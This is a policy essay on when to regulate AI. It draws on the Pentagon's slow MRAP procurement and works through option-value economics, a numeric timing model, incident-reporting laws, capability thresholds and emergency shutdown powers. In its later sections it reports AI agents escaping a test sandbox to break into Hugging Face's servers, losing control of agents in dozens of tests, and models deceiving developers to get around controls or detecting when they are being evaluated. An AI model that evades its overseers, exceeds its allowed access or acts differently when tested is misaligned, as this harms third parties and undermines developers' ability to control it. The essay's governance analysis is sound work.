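The MRAP's best known sceptics were Andrew Krepinevich and Dakota Wood of the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a Washington think tank. They published *Of IEDs and MRAPs* in October 2007, five months after Gates made the vehicle his first priority. The think tank's summary begins, "Simple solutions to complex problems are inherently attractive and almost always wrong." Krepinevich and Wood (2007) accepted that troops needed some MRAPs, for example to clear routes and dispose of bombs. They objected to replacing the whole light fleet in a rush, and could find no adequate analysis to support doing so.

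They worried most that the vehicles would get in the way of winning the war. Army doctrine held that soldiers defeat insurgents by protecting civilians and learning from them, which is difficult from behind armour. Lieutenant General Ray Odierno, who commanded the coalition's ground forces in Iraq, had told his troops to "get out and walk". A week before the critique appeared, Gates himself said that the only way to defeat roadside bombs in the long run was to get tips from local people.

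Krepinevich and Wood also expected drawbacks. Insurgents already had penetrators that worked even against the Abrams tank. Heavier trucks burn more fuel, perhaps twice as much, so the Army would need more supply convoys, whose lightly armoured vehicles would give insurgents more targets. An MRAP might need a dedicated driver and an assistant on top of the usual team of four, which would put more soldiers at risk. The vehicles were too big for the C-130, the standard transport aircraft, so the services might throw them away after the war like "Million Dollar Kleenex".

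The last prediction was largely correct, since the Pentagon later scrapped or gave away many MRAPs. The finding that heavy vehicles saved few additional lives in 2008 also supports their doubts about replacing the whole fleet. But they offered no estimate of the effect on convoys, and their argument about doctrine proves less than they wanted, because soldiers can ride to a village in an MRAP, get out and walk. Gates evidently saw no conflict between seeking tips and buying MRAPs. According to Lamb and colleagues, he later cited the vehicles' slow arrival as a prime example of the Pentagon's institutional resistance.

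Christian (2009), in *Of MRAPs, IEDs and M1114s*, thought the sceptics had won, praised the Marine Corps for resisting "MRAP hysteria" and doubted that even the lightest MRAP could cope with Afghanistan's roads. But these objections were about which vehicle to send, and the Pentagon responded with the M-ATV.

Much of what Krepinevich and Wood disliked resulted from waiting, even though their criticism can easily be read as a case for it. If somebody had done the study that General Nyland requested in March 2005, the Pentagon would have had at least part of the analysis that Krepinevich and Wood found missing in 2007. Ordering about a thousand vehicles in 2005 would also have been a much smaller gamble than ordering more than 15,000 two years later.

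### What counts as evidence

The dispute over "evidence-based" AI policy is about how much proof a rule needs and who must provide it. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2024), by Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors, argued that risks should meet a high standard of evidence before lawmakers adopt "highly committal" policies.

Casper and colleagues reply that the available evidence tends to make risks look smaller than they are, partly because companies choose what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened users in February 2023, the company fixed the problems but never published a report on their cause. Gradual effects on society are also harder to measure than offensive sentences. And a dangerous system can work well for a long time. The space shuttle Challenger completed nine flights before it broke apart on its tenth.

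They add that five of the 17 authors had ties to AI companies that the article did not disclose. Readers should have been told, but the ties do not make the argument wrong. The better reply is to distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with a system, from process rules, which govern how they do it. A ban on releasing a system is substantive, while a requirement to register large models or report incidents is a process rule. Casper and colleagues accept that uncertainty can be a reason to postpone a ban, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because those rules produce the missing information.

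They list 15 such measures, including independent risk assessments, protection for whistleblowers and documentation of how to shut a model down. By their count in February 2025, the European Union had adopted nine in full and five in part. The United States had adopted one, a government institute for AI safety.

Casper and colleagues call the downside of registration "practically negligible", which seems right for a form that only the largest developers fill in. The claim is less convincing for the whole list, because independent assessments take time and money. Casper and colleagues also want courts to compare a developer's documents with those of its competitors, so someone could later use a candid report to sue. They regard that as useful pressure, and point out that leading developers have already promised to do much of what the list requires. But the mere prospect of liability apparently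 reduced patenting in implants, so this pressure could also discourage innovation.

The Center for AI Policy's *Finding the Evidence for Evidence-Based AI Regulations* (2024) makes a similar case for collecting information first. It argues that even if today's safety tests were worthless, that would count only against substantive requirements. It also rejects the idea that nobody can foresee a disaster that has never happened, citing geologists who expected Mount St. Helens to erupt after more than a century of quiet. But those geologists had traces of the volcano's earlier eruptions and weeks of earthquakes as evidence. AI researchers have test results but no record of past catastrophes, so their forecasts deserve attention but less confidence.

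The two camps have since moved closer. In the month he vetoed SB 1047, Newsom asked three academics to organise a report on AI policy, and Bommasani became one of its two lead writers. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) count observed harm, historical comparisons, simulations and deliberate attempts to break a system as evidence. They write that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict reliably that it could cause extensive harm. They also report that the evidence on some severe risks had grown since the veto. OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94 per cent of expert virologists, and Anthropic had added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. They recommend more disclosure, outside testing and reporting of harmful events, much as Casper and colleagues do.

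The remaining disagreement is mainly about rules that restrict release, and a general promise to follow the evidence won't settle it. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) observes that two administrations with sharply different views of regulation both told federal agencies to base decisions on evidence. Some of that evidence reaches agencies through public comments, and some commenters are advocates who choose material that favours their own solutions.

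In the Humvee case, how much evidence the Pentagon had before 2003 depends on what counts as evidence. It had ample evidence in 1994 by the California report's broad standard, including casualty records from Rhodesia and its own engineers' report on Somalia, but none until 2003 if only heavy American losses to roadside bombs count.

### Mistakes that nobody can undo

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but cannot foresee its harms. By the time the harms are clear, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge did not think better forecasts would solve this, and advised people to choose technologies and policies they could correct later. Winter and Bullock apply similar reasoning to AI in *Radical Optionality*.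 They want governments to start building their capacity to regulate now, to keep as many options open as possible.

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, worked out what such options are worth for land that nobody can restore after building on it. The same reasoning applies to a developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights. Suppose publication brings a benefit of 10 in the first year. After that it brings either a benefit of 60 or, if criminals find the model useful, a loss of 40, with equal probability. The later outcomes average 10, so publishing now is worth 20, and publishing a year later regardless of what the developer learns is worth 10. A developer that waits to learn the outcome before deciding will publish only in the good case. That gives it a half chance of 60, worth 30, so waiting is better than publishing now.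 The quasi-option value is the 20 the developer gains by using the new information instead of publishing a year later regardless. The OECD defines it as the value of information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

Acting at once is sometimes better than waiting. If the first year's benefit were 25, publishing at once would be worth 35, more than waiting. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, also stress that the argument for waiting holds when information arrives whether or not anyone builds. If people can learn only by building, they have more reason to build something, though perhaps only something small. For AI, the equivalent would be a limited release.

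The value of waiting can also support the case for delay made by a company or legislature that fears a costly rule. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) proves that Arrow and Fisher's option value is mathematically the same as the value to a firm of postponing an investment it cannot recover. Equipment that a regulation forces companies to buy is such an investment. *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy* (Pindyck, 1998) therefore weighs the money sunk in complying with a policy, which is a reason to wait, against permanent damage, which is a reason to act early.

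In Pindyck's basic model, a government should adopt a permanent policy only when the cost of the damage exceeds the usual break-even point by a factor of γ/(γ − 1). If that cost has no upward or downward trend,

γ = ½ + √(¼ + 2i/σ²)

where i is the discount rate and σ measures how unpredictably the cost varies from year to year. With i at 4 per cent and σ at 20 per cent, γ is 2 and so is the factor. The damage has to be twice as costly as an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits would require. According to the economist Charles Sims, the sunk cost of policy often outweighs irreversible damage in such models. But the case for delay weakens if a government can repeal the policy and companies can recover most of what they spent. A reporting duty comes closer to this than a ban that drives a company out of business.

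Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, apply the idea to AI. In their model, each sector of the economy can switch to a new technology that grows faster than the old one but may prove disastrous. If it does, some sectors cannot switch back. In their worked example, the chance of a disaster is 20 per cent at the start. If one is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive, and half of the sectors that have switched are stuck. Confidence grows slowly as time passes without a disaster. By their formula, ten such years reduce the chance from 20 to about 13 per cent. The best path in the example is to adopt the technology first in the sectors where a disaster would do least damage and take about 40 years to reach the rest.

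If the technology grows faster still, the best adoption path takes almost 60 years, because in the model a more capable technology also does more damage when it goes wrong. If the damages are small, faster growth instead justifies faster adoption. Companies in the model that bear only part of the damage adopt too quickly, and a government can improve on this by keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until it has proved fairly safe.

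The forty-year figure is only illustrative, and Acemoglu and Lensman warn that the true values are very uncertain. Their most questionable assumption is that society learns at the same rate however few people use the technology. Gans (2025) drops this assumption in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*. If regulators discover harms only through real use, faster adoption generally reveals them sooner, and the case for speed is stronger when people can reverse the adoption. This turns the precautionary argument "on its head", according to *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence* in Economic Policy. In a 2024 Oman Observer article, *The right way to regulate AI*, Gans recommends more small experiments and ways to make adoption easier to reverse.

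Which of them is right depends on the danger. Testers would have struggled to discover in a laboratory how months of conversation with a companion chatbot can harm a lonely teenager. But experts can study whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon before its release, and nobody should want to learn the answer from an attack. These tests may still mislead, since Bommasani and colleagues report that models can often detect when someone is evaluating them.

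### Paying afterwards or complying beforehand

Liability of the kind Hawley proposed would also let a government act early. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) compares liability with regulation on four grounds: who knows more about the risk, whether the responsible party could pay for all the damage, whether anyone would sue, and what each system costs to run.

AI developers usually know their models better than officials do, which favours liability. Liability also costs less to run, because courts deal only with cases in which somebody complains of harm, whereas a regulator has to check careful and careless companies alike. The other two grounds depend on the harm. Liability suits an invented court citation, because the victim can see the error and the loss is limited, but it is poorly suited to a cyberattack that cripples hospitals in several countries.

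In *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, Shavell (1984) found that neither liability nor regulation is always better and that using both is generally best. A regulator with imperfect knowledge can set a minimum standard, and the threat of lawsuits gives companies a reason to do more where they know the minimum is too low.

### A simple model of timing

The following model is an original illustration, and all its numbers are invented except the delay. It compares adopting a rule now with adopting the same rule after an incident. Harm and cost are in the same units, such as millions of dollars.

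| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| p | Chance that the danger is real | Unknown |
| h | Harm per month if it is real | 10 |
| r | Share of the harm that the rule prevents | 0.5 |
| D | Months until reactive protection works | 33 |
| R | Extra cost of retrofitting | 40 |
| c | Burden of the rule per month | 2 |
| H | Months considered | 60 |

The 33 months are roughly the time from the Marines' request of February 2005 to the MRAP's initial operational capability.

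A government that acts early pays for the rule throughout. If the danger is real, people also suffer the harm that the rule fails to prevent:

cost of acting early = cH + p(1 − r)hH

Waiting costs nothing if the danger is not real. If it is, people suffer the full harm for D months. For the remaining months they suffer the reduced harm and bear the burden of the rule, and somebody has to pay for the retrofit:

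cost of waiting = p[hD + (1 − r)h(H − D) + c(H − D) + R]

Subtracting one from the other and collecting terms shows that early action costs less when

p(rhD + R) > c[(1 − p)H + pD]

The left side is the chance that the danger is real, multiplied by the sum of the harm prevented during the delay and the saving on the retrofit. The right side is the extra burden of starting early, which lasts for D months if the danger is real and for all H months if it is not.

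With the numbers in the table, the condition becomes 205p > 120 − 54p, so early action is worthwhile when p is above about 0.46. If the government drops the rule after 12 months when the danger turns out not to be real, the condition becomes 205p > 24 + 42p, and the threshold falls to about 0.15. A rule that is easy to withdraw can therefore be worth adopting even when the danger is probably not real.

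This assumes that a year is long enough to find out whether the danger is real. That would be difficult if the rule prevented nearly all the harm, because a well-controlled danger looks much like no danger. Here half of the harm would still occur, so people would probably notice it.

The threshold moves a good deal when the assumptions change.

| Assumption changed | Threshold if the rule stays | Threshold if a needless rule ends after 12 months |
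|---|---|---|
| None | 0.46 | 0.15 |
| Reactive protection takes 22 months | 0.53 | 0.18 |
| Reactive protection takes 1 month and needs no retrofit | 0.98 | 0.89 |
| The rule prevents a quarter of the harm | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| The rule costs 4 a month, early or late | 0.77 | 0.40 |

The delay, D, matters most. A delay of twenty-two months, about the time from the death of the boy in Florida to the start of California's law on companion chatbots, changes the result only slightly. But if a developer can repair a hosted model within a month, waiting is better unless the danger is almost certain. This is the best argument for patience with ordinary faults in AI products, as long as the developer notices the fault and knows how to fix it. For an open-weight model, D may be longer than any period a government would consider.

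The model requires only a judgment of whether p is above or below a threshold, which is easier to make than an exact estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor would object that nobody knows p, which is true of the dangers they have in mind. But a legislature that waits because p is unknown is still acting as if p were below the threshold.

### A first incident that nobody can recover from

Waiting for an incident before tightening rules works only if people survive the first one and can learn from it. Three Mile Island was close to ideal because it frightened the industry and hurt hardly anyone. The break-in at Hugging Face may also have taught a lesson while doing little harm. But nobody can choose how large the first incident will be.

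Let q be the chance that, if the danger is real, the first incident causes an unrecoverable loss L. An early rule prevents the share r of such incidents. A reactive rule prevents none, because it comes after the incident that prompts it. The condition for acting early becomes

p(rhD + R + rqL) > c[(1 − p)H + pD]

If q is 5 per cent and L is 10,000, or 1,000 months of ordinary harm, the threshold falls from 0.46 to 0.24. If a needless rule ends after a year, the threshold falls from 0.15 to 0.06.

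The new term does not contain D, so a quick response gives no protection against this kind of loss. With repairs that take one month and need no retrofit, the possibility of an unrecoverable incident lowers the threshold from 0.98 to 0.32. The fact that developers can update hosted models quickly is therefore a good reason to wait for evidence of flattery or invented citations, but not for evidence that a model can help start an epidemic.

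Noam Kolt, a legal scholar, goes further and argues that regulators should give worst cases extra weight when they compare the costs and benefits of AI rules. He notes that people, including lawmakers, systematically overlook rare disasters. The formula above gives L no extra weight, but L already dominates the result. That is also the weakness of such arguments, because anyone who assumes a large enough L can justify almost any rule against almost any danger.

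Advocates of a rule should be able to describe how the loss would happen and point to tests that make some step of it plausible. They should also explain why their rule would prevent that loss, because r may be far lower for a catastrophe than for everyday harm. For example, a filter that stops half of all amateurs might not stop the one skilled team that could do the most damage.

### What the model leaves out

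The model treats r as fixed, but attackers adapt. Moulton (2009, *Rethinking IED Strategies*) argued that coalition forces could not "out-armor or out-engineer" roadside bombs, although they could reduce the effects. People who want to misuse AI similarly look for ways around its filters. An early rule gives them more time to find these, so it may protect less by the time the worst attacks come. This is a reason to expect a lower r, and to prefer rules that make attacks harder in general over rules that block one known method.

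Some rules don't work at all. If r is zero, early action is never worthwhile with these numbers, even if the danger is certain. The model also leaves out the false confidence that a weak rule can create, as the purchase of M1114s did in 2005. A government that acts early therefore needs a way to find out whether its rule works, which may be harder before there has been an incident to learn from.

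Competition between countries can reduce the benefit of a rule and raise its cost. Stoica warns that if regulation slows American developers while others advance, leadership will move elsewhere and AI will be no safer worldwide. In the model, r falls because foreign systems remain dangerous, and c rises because domestic companies lose business. The size of the effect depends on the rule, since reporting an incident barely reduces a developer's lead, whereas a long ban on release could eliminate it. Bommasani and colleagues add that safety or quality failures could themselves damage the credibility of American AI abroad.

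Finally, in the model, a government adopts the same rule whether it acts early or late. In practice, it may adopt a harsher one after a shock, just as the Pentagon rushed to buy so many MRAPs that it later had to dispose of thousands. If rules written after an incident cost 4 a month instead of 2, the threshold for acting early falls from 0.46 to 0.38. People who fear heavy regulation therefore have a reason to support a modest rule now.

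A government may also fail to react at all, as Congress had by early December 2026. If no rule follows an incident within the 60 months and nobody pays for a retrofit, the threshold is 0.40, which is also lower than 0.46. With these numbers, then, the case for waiting is strongest when the government can be relied on to give a measured response to an incident.

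## Rules written in advance and set off by evidence

A legislature can decide in advance what will happen if certain evidence appears, rather than choosing between a strict rule now and an improvised one after a disaster. Such a rule needs a trigger, a condition fixed in advance that sets off a stated action. The rule imposes little burden while the danger remains doubtful, and it spares officials from arguing during a crisis about who should act. Its value depends on what sets it off, who must then act, how fast, and what happens if they do nothing.

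### The Pentagon's 120-day channel

The Pentagon created a rule like this at about the time the Marines asked for MRAPs. In September 2004 it set up the Joint Rapid Acquisition Cell, which tracked urgent requests from regional commanders and tried to speed them up. If an unmet need could lead to deaths or a failed mission, the troops were supposed to have a solution within 120 days. The Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff issued the procedure for these requests in July 2005. A request had to involve a threat to life or to the mission, and the need had to be one that planners had not foreseen and that the Pentagon could meet within days, weeks or months. The Joint Staff checked the request, and the cell then decided who should fill it.

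The MRAP request of February 2005 was a good candidate for the joint procedure, although a strict reader might have objected that engineers had foreseen the need since 1991. It never entered that procedure, which the Department of Defense Inspector General attributes to paperwork. Hejlik had sent the request through the Marine Corps five months before the joint procedure existed, and the new procedure gave a service's own staff no way to transfer a request into it. The staff at Quantico could have asked the commanders in Iraq to resubmit it, but did not. Hejlik later told the auditors that it probably should have been a joint request from the start.

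The requests of 2006 did use the joint channel, but the Pentagon still took far longer than 120 days. Marine commanders submitted the first request on 21 May, so the 120 days would have ended on 18 September. The first contract came in November and the first vehicles the following February. The cell sent regular progress reports to the Deputy Secretary of Defense, who could see a delay and end it, but the Inspector General mentions no other consequence for missing the target.

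In December 2008 the auditors recommended letting a service's staff send any request that might concern several services to the regional commander, who could endorse it and pass it to the Joint Staff. The Joint Staff and the Marine Corps agreed. Congress also ordered an independent study of how the Pentagon handled urgent needs.

Later reviews do not show that the channel became faster. GAO found in 2010 that money was not always available for joint requests, partly because nobody had the main responsibility for using the secretary's power to redirect funds. In 2011 it counted at least 31 bodies that handled urgent needs and found that the Pentagon had no common measures for judging their performance, so the Pentagon had no reliable way to tell how often it met the deadline it had set itself.

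### Reports of serious incidents

The AI rules closest to this channel are duties to report incidents. California's 2025 law on frontier models, SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, gives developers of the most capable models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. The limit falls to 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury (Zhang et al.). The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation by a large developer. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, sets a limit of 72 hours.

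SB 53's definition of an incident is narrow. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, from the research institute LawAI, examines it alongside the European rules. Three of the four categories require physical harm or very large losses. A developer must report the theft of a model's weights, or a loss of control over the model, only if somebody dies or is injured. If a foreign government stole the weights and nobody was hurt, the developer would not have to tell the state. A catastrophe counts if it causes 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The fourth category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

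The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. This duty began in August 2025, and a year later the Commission gained the power to fine developers who ignore it. A voluntary Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, gives signatories two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach.

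The Act's definition of a serious incident does not fit general-purpose models well. Its drafters wrote it for AI products with a specific purpose, such as a hiring tool, and did not revise it when they added rules for general-purpose models after ChatGPT appeared. The definition covers death, serious harm to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. "Property" seems to mean physical objects, which would exclude most cyberattacks. The Commission's guidelines treat serious cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents too, but the guidelines do not bind the courts.

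A separate duty covers serious incidents involving high-risk products, such as systems that screen job applicants. It was due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the rules for such products by more than a year. Colorado also delayed the main provisions of its 2024 law on discrimination by automated systems until at least June 2026, according to *Mapping AI Policy*. A start date two years away gives companies time to prepare, but opponents can use that time to change the law before anyone has seen it work.

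### Thresholds that developers set for themselves

Developers' own safety frameworks can take effect earlier because a test result triggers them, rather than an injury. The developer names a dangerous capability, describes how it will test for it, and says what it will do if a model has it. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework sets two capability levels. At the "high" level, OpenAI must add safeguards before releasing a model, and at the "critical" level, it must have safeguards in place during development.

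In August 2026, OpenAI said that its upcoming model Astra had reached a critical threshold because it might be able to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks on its own. According to Fortune (2026), the company paused some internal work on Astra until it had stronger security controls. This is how a threshold should work, but the announcement came within about a month of news of the break-in at Hugging Face, which may have made OpenAI more cautious than the framework alone would have. OpenAI released Astra later that year.

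The obvious weakness is that the company bound by a threshold can rewrite it. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to stop training more capable models unless it could guarantee adequate safeguards in advance. It argued that a pause by one company would achieve little if its rivals carried on, and promised to publish regular risk reports instead. OpenAI's 2025 framework lets it relax its requirements if a competitor releases a dangerous model without similar protection. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause.

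SB 53 makes this harder to do quietly. Large developers must publish a framework and follow it, and if they change it materially, they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. The state can therefore enforce a promise that would otherwise be voluntary, but only as far as the promise is clear.

A dispute in February 2026 tested that limit. A watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing its GPT-5.3-Codex model without safeguards that the framework required for models with high cyber capabilities. OpenAI denied this, saying that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards applied only to models that could also act on their own for long periods. The attorney general's office told Fortune (2026) that it could not confirm or deny any investigation. SB 53 may reward developers for writing vague frameworks, because vague wording leaves them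 more room for interpretation.

One remedy is for someone other than the developers to set the minimum. The EU's Code of Practice leaves the thresholds to developers, but it requires them to define at least one level of capability that no current model has reached and to estimate when their models might pass it. These requirements give officials some time to plan. California's governor has proposed that the state set baseline standards.

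But it would be a mistake to make the numbers permanent. SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and as methods improve, smaller models will be able to do what only the largest can do now. According to LawAI, it is unclear from public data whether the model mainly responsible for the break-in exceeded that threshold. Bommasani and colleagues recommend providing a way to replace the measure as well as update the threshold. Such changes are compatible with preventing developers from loosening the rules on their own.

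### Powers to stop a model

A regulator with an emergency power can act without waiting for the developer. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Like any withdrawal, such an order would not affect existing copies of an open-weight model.

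China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics. Official guidance published that September sorts the AI incidents into ten types and four levels of severity. Zhang and colleagues still consider these preparations underdeveloped, and suggest requiring developers to adopt capability thresholds.

As of early December 2026, no American state had a law written to let it order a frontier model shut down in an emergency, but California was moving towards one. Governor Newsom had vetoed a compulsory off switch in 2024. On 18 September 2026 he ordered state agencies to recommend by 16 November how to require one (Kuang, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, 2026). The agencies' proposals include an immediate shutdown order in an emergency, compulsory testing by outsiders, and a power to cap the use of AI that designs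 its own successors (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

These were still only recommendations. On 1 December Newsom said that four legislators had drafted bills based on them, and that he would issue an order letting agencies begin the administrative work before any bill passed. A law passed in a special session could take effect at once, but Wolffe (2026), in *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI safety rules*, thought the decision to call one would more likely fall to Newsom's successor, Xavier Becerra, who had promised "real shutdown authority". Newsom's plan could shorten the response lag even if the legislature takes months, because hiring staff and writing forms can delay a new law as much as the vote does.

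An emergency power can also outlast its purpose. In 2018 Congress let federal agencies exclude suppliers that posed a "supply chain risk". The committee reports and hearings behind the law were about hidden sabotage and espionage, and cited the Russian software company Kaspersky and the Chinese manufacturers Huawei and ZTE as examples. In March 2026 the Pentagon used the law in its dispute with Anthropic, which had openly refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons.

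A federal appeals court upheld the decision two to one. The law covers anyone who might "manipulate" a product, and the majority read the word in its ordinary sense of skilful handling, which requires no bad intent. LawAI objects that almost any design choice would then count as manipulation, including a software company's decision to stop updating an old program. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case.

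The Pentagon may have had good reason to want a supplier without such limits, and Anthropic accepted that the Pentagon could buy elsewhere. But the case shows how broadly officials can use a power when the law is vague about what triggers it. A right to go to court gives only partial protection, because judges apply the law as written. A shutdown law would be harder to misuse if it listed observable conditions, such as a model attacking computers outside its developer's control, and made each order expire after a short time unless a court renewed it.

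### Expiry and review dates

If legislators do nothing, a rule with an expiry date ends, while a rule with a review date continues unchanged. People who fear a needless rule will therefore prefer an expiry date, and people who fear that a distracted legislature will let a useful protection lapse will prefer a review date. An expiry date also makes acting early worthwhile at a lower probability of danger.

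An expiry date does not guarantee that anyone will reconsider a rule. In 2018, Congress set the supply chain power to expire after five years, and it later extended the power to the end of 2033. Opponents of regulation can use expiry dates too, as in the draft in Congress that would have overridden state AI laws for three years.

Review clauses are more common in AI law. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to advise the legislature every year, starting by January 2027, on whether to update the definitions of the models and developers the law covers. The European Commission must consider each year whether to change the AI Act's lists of banned and high-risk uses. Neither review changes the rules by itself. LawAI suggests letting California's emergency office add types of reportable incident by regulation, which would be quicker than passing a new law but would give the office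 more discretion.

| Instrument | What sets it off | Who must act, and how fast | If nobody acts | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 incident report | Death, injury, catastrophic loss or dangerous deception | Developer, 15 days or 24 hours | Fine of up to $1 million | In force |
| EU incident report | "Serious incident" | Developer, "without undue delay" | Fine | In force, definition unsettled |
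| Capability threshold | Developer's own test | Developer, before release or further work | Fine in California if it breaks its published framework | In use, some promises weakened |
| EU order to restrict a model | Commission's decision | Developer, by the date in the order | Fine | Available since August 2026 |
| California shutdown order | Emergency | Developer, at once | Not settled | Proposal |
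| Expiry date | Calendar | Legislature | Rule ends | Varies by law |
| Annual review | Calendar | Agency or Commission | Rule continues | Required by SB 53 and the AI Act |

### The July break-in under these rules

The break-in at Hugging Face tested several of these rules at once. Hugging Face found the intrusion, stopped it and announced it on 16 July, before OpenAI had linked the break-in to its own test. OpenAI identified its models as the attackers on 21 July, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026).

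California's reporting law did not apply. Mission Local reports that an official of the emergency office told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold". Nobody had died or been injured, and the law's category for deceptive models excludes behaviour during a safety evaluation, which OpenAI was running. Developers run sealed tests to find out whether a model will lie, so it makes sense to exclude lies told inside one, but much less sense to exclude what a model does after it has left the test and entered another company's servers.

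OpenAI reported the attack to the European AI Office. LawAI gives no date, so it is unclear whether the company met the Code's five-day limit. The law may not have required a report, because the attack damaged no physical property and OpenAI never intended to release the model that carried out most of it. But another model involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, went on sale on 9 July, and the Code covers incidents to which a model contributed indirectly. LawAI concludes that Sol's part in the attack brought the whole incident within the Act, though a court might disagree. The Commission could not yet have fined OpenAI for failing to report the attack, because its power to do so began in August.

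The company was less forthcoming about other incidents. It did not report to the AI Office that its agents had flooded RubyGems, a public library of software packages, in May. It has not said whether it reported a breach of an Australian government health portal in June.

Capability thresholds did little to prevent the break-in because it happened during the kind of test they depend on. OpenAI had switched off the model's usual safety filters to measure how well it could hack, which is reasonable if the surrounding system is secure. A framework whose main safeguards take effect at release gives the public poor protection against accidents in the lab.

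The outside inquiry by METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, was also limited. It could cover only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May. The two organisations agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards or how well it had responded. OpenAI could set these terms because no law required it to allow an outside inquiry.

In the end the state relied on general powers it already had. The attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation in September, served a subpoena on the 30th and sued on 16 November under laws against unfair competition and public nuisance. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during tests, but had disclosed only 27. If that is right, an investigation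 revealed some 50 incidents that neither the reporting law nor voluntary disclosure had.

The suit asks for $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. If a court counted one violation per incident, 80 incidents would cost them $400,000 in total, though another way of counting might give a much larger sum. A court order to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out for a problem every major laboratory had identified. It pointed to its published reports, stronger safeguards and a new framework for recognising agents that act against instructions. It had also asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

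### Near misses and unread reports

The break-in was close to a near miss, and LawAI would require California's developers to report such events even if no one is hurt. The reportable events include a model getting around its developer's controls, an attack by a model acting on its own, and the theft of unreleased weights. An engineer can observe these events, whereas a "materially increased" risk is a matter of opinion. Developers would also have to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents, so they could not avoid reporting by failing to look.

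A study of past incidents suggests that the weak point is looking for evidence. Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026), in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, started with 1,365 records in the AI Incident Database and removed scams, deliberate misuse, misinformation and other unsuitable cases, which left 480 incidents from 2020 to 2026. They then searched the reports for evidence that companies had met nine provisions of the EU AI Act, the EU's data protection law and a voluntary American framework.

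In 77.1 per cent of the 480 incidents, the study found no evidence of the monitoring that the AI Act requires. Of the incidents where the duty to report a serious incident seemed relevant, 82.9 per cent showed no sign of a report. Companies withdrew or suspended a system in 57.5 per cent of cases, but usually after the harm and under outside pressure. Only 24 incidents came to light through a company's own monitoring, and journalists, users, researchers, regulators and courts found the rest.

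These numbers do not measure how often companies broke the law. The AI Act's duties for high-risk products could not have applied to most of the incidents, which happened before those duties were due to start and often outside Europe. The researchers relied largely on keywords in public reports, which would not show whether a company had reported confidentially to a regulator. The database also misses problems that companies found and fixed in private, so the true share of incidents found internally must be higher than 5 per cent.

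Mumtaz and colleagues found full or partial compliance with the monitoring duty in 87.5 per cent of incidents that companies detected themselves, against 5.3 per cent of the rest. This comparison, their most striking, is weaker than it looks. They warn that companies with good monitoring may be better run in general. A more basic problem is that their test for monitoring partly depended on how the incident came to light, so a company that detected its own incident was likely to pass almost by definition. The study is better evidence that outsiders find most of the AI failures that become public, which is a reason to accept reports from users and researchers as well as developers.

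More reports are useful only if somebody reads them. In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, Gailmard, Spence and colleagues draw on the systems that doctors, drug makers and airlines use to report accidents and near misses. They warn that a broad or vague duty to report can discourage people from taking part or leave a regulator with too many poor reports. They would at first require reports only for a short list of severe events and keep reporting voluntary for lesser ones. They also point out that regulators have little money. The US AI Safety Institute had a budget of $10 million in 2024, while Anthropic received a single investment of $4 billion from Amazon.

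This need not conflict with LawAI's longer list, because the two proposals concern different groups. A system open to every business and user of AI could receive huge numbers of complaints, so it makes sense to require reports of only a narrow set of incidents there. Only a handful of companies build frontier models, and a small office with technical staff could manage even the 80 incidents alleged at OpenAI. Early knowledge of near misses at these companies is also the most useful, since other developers may have the same weakness.

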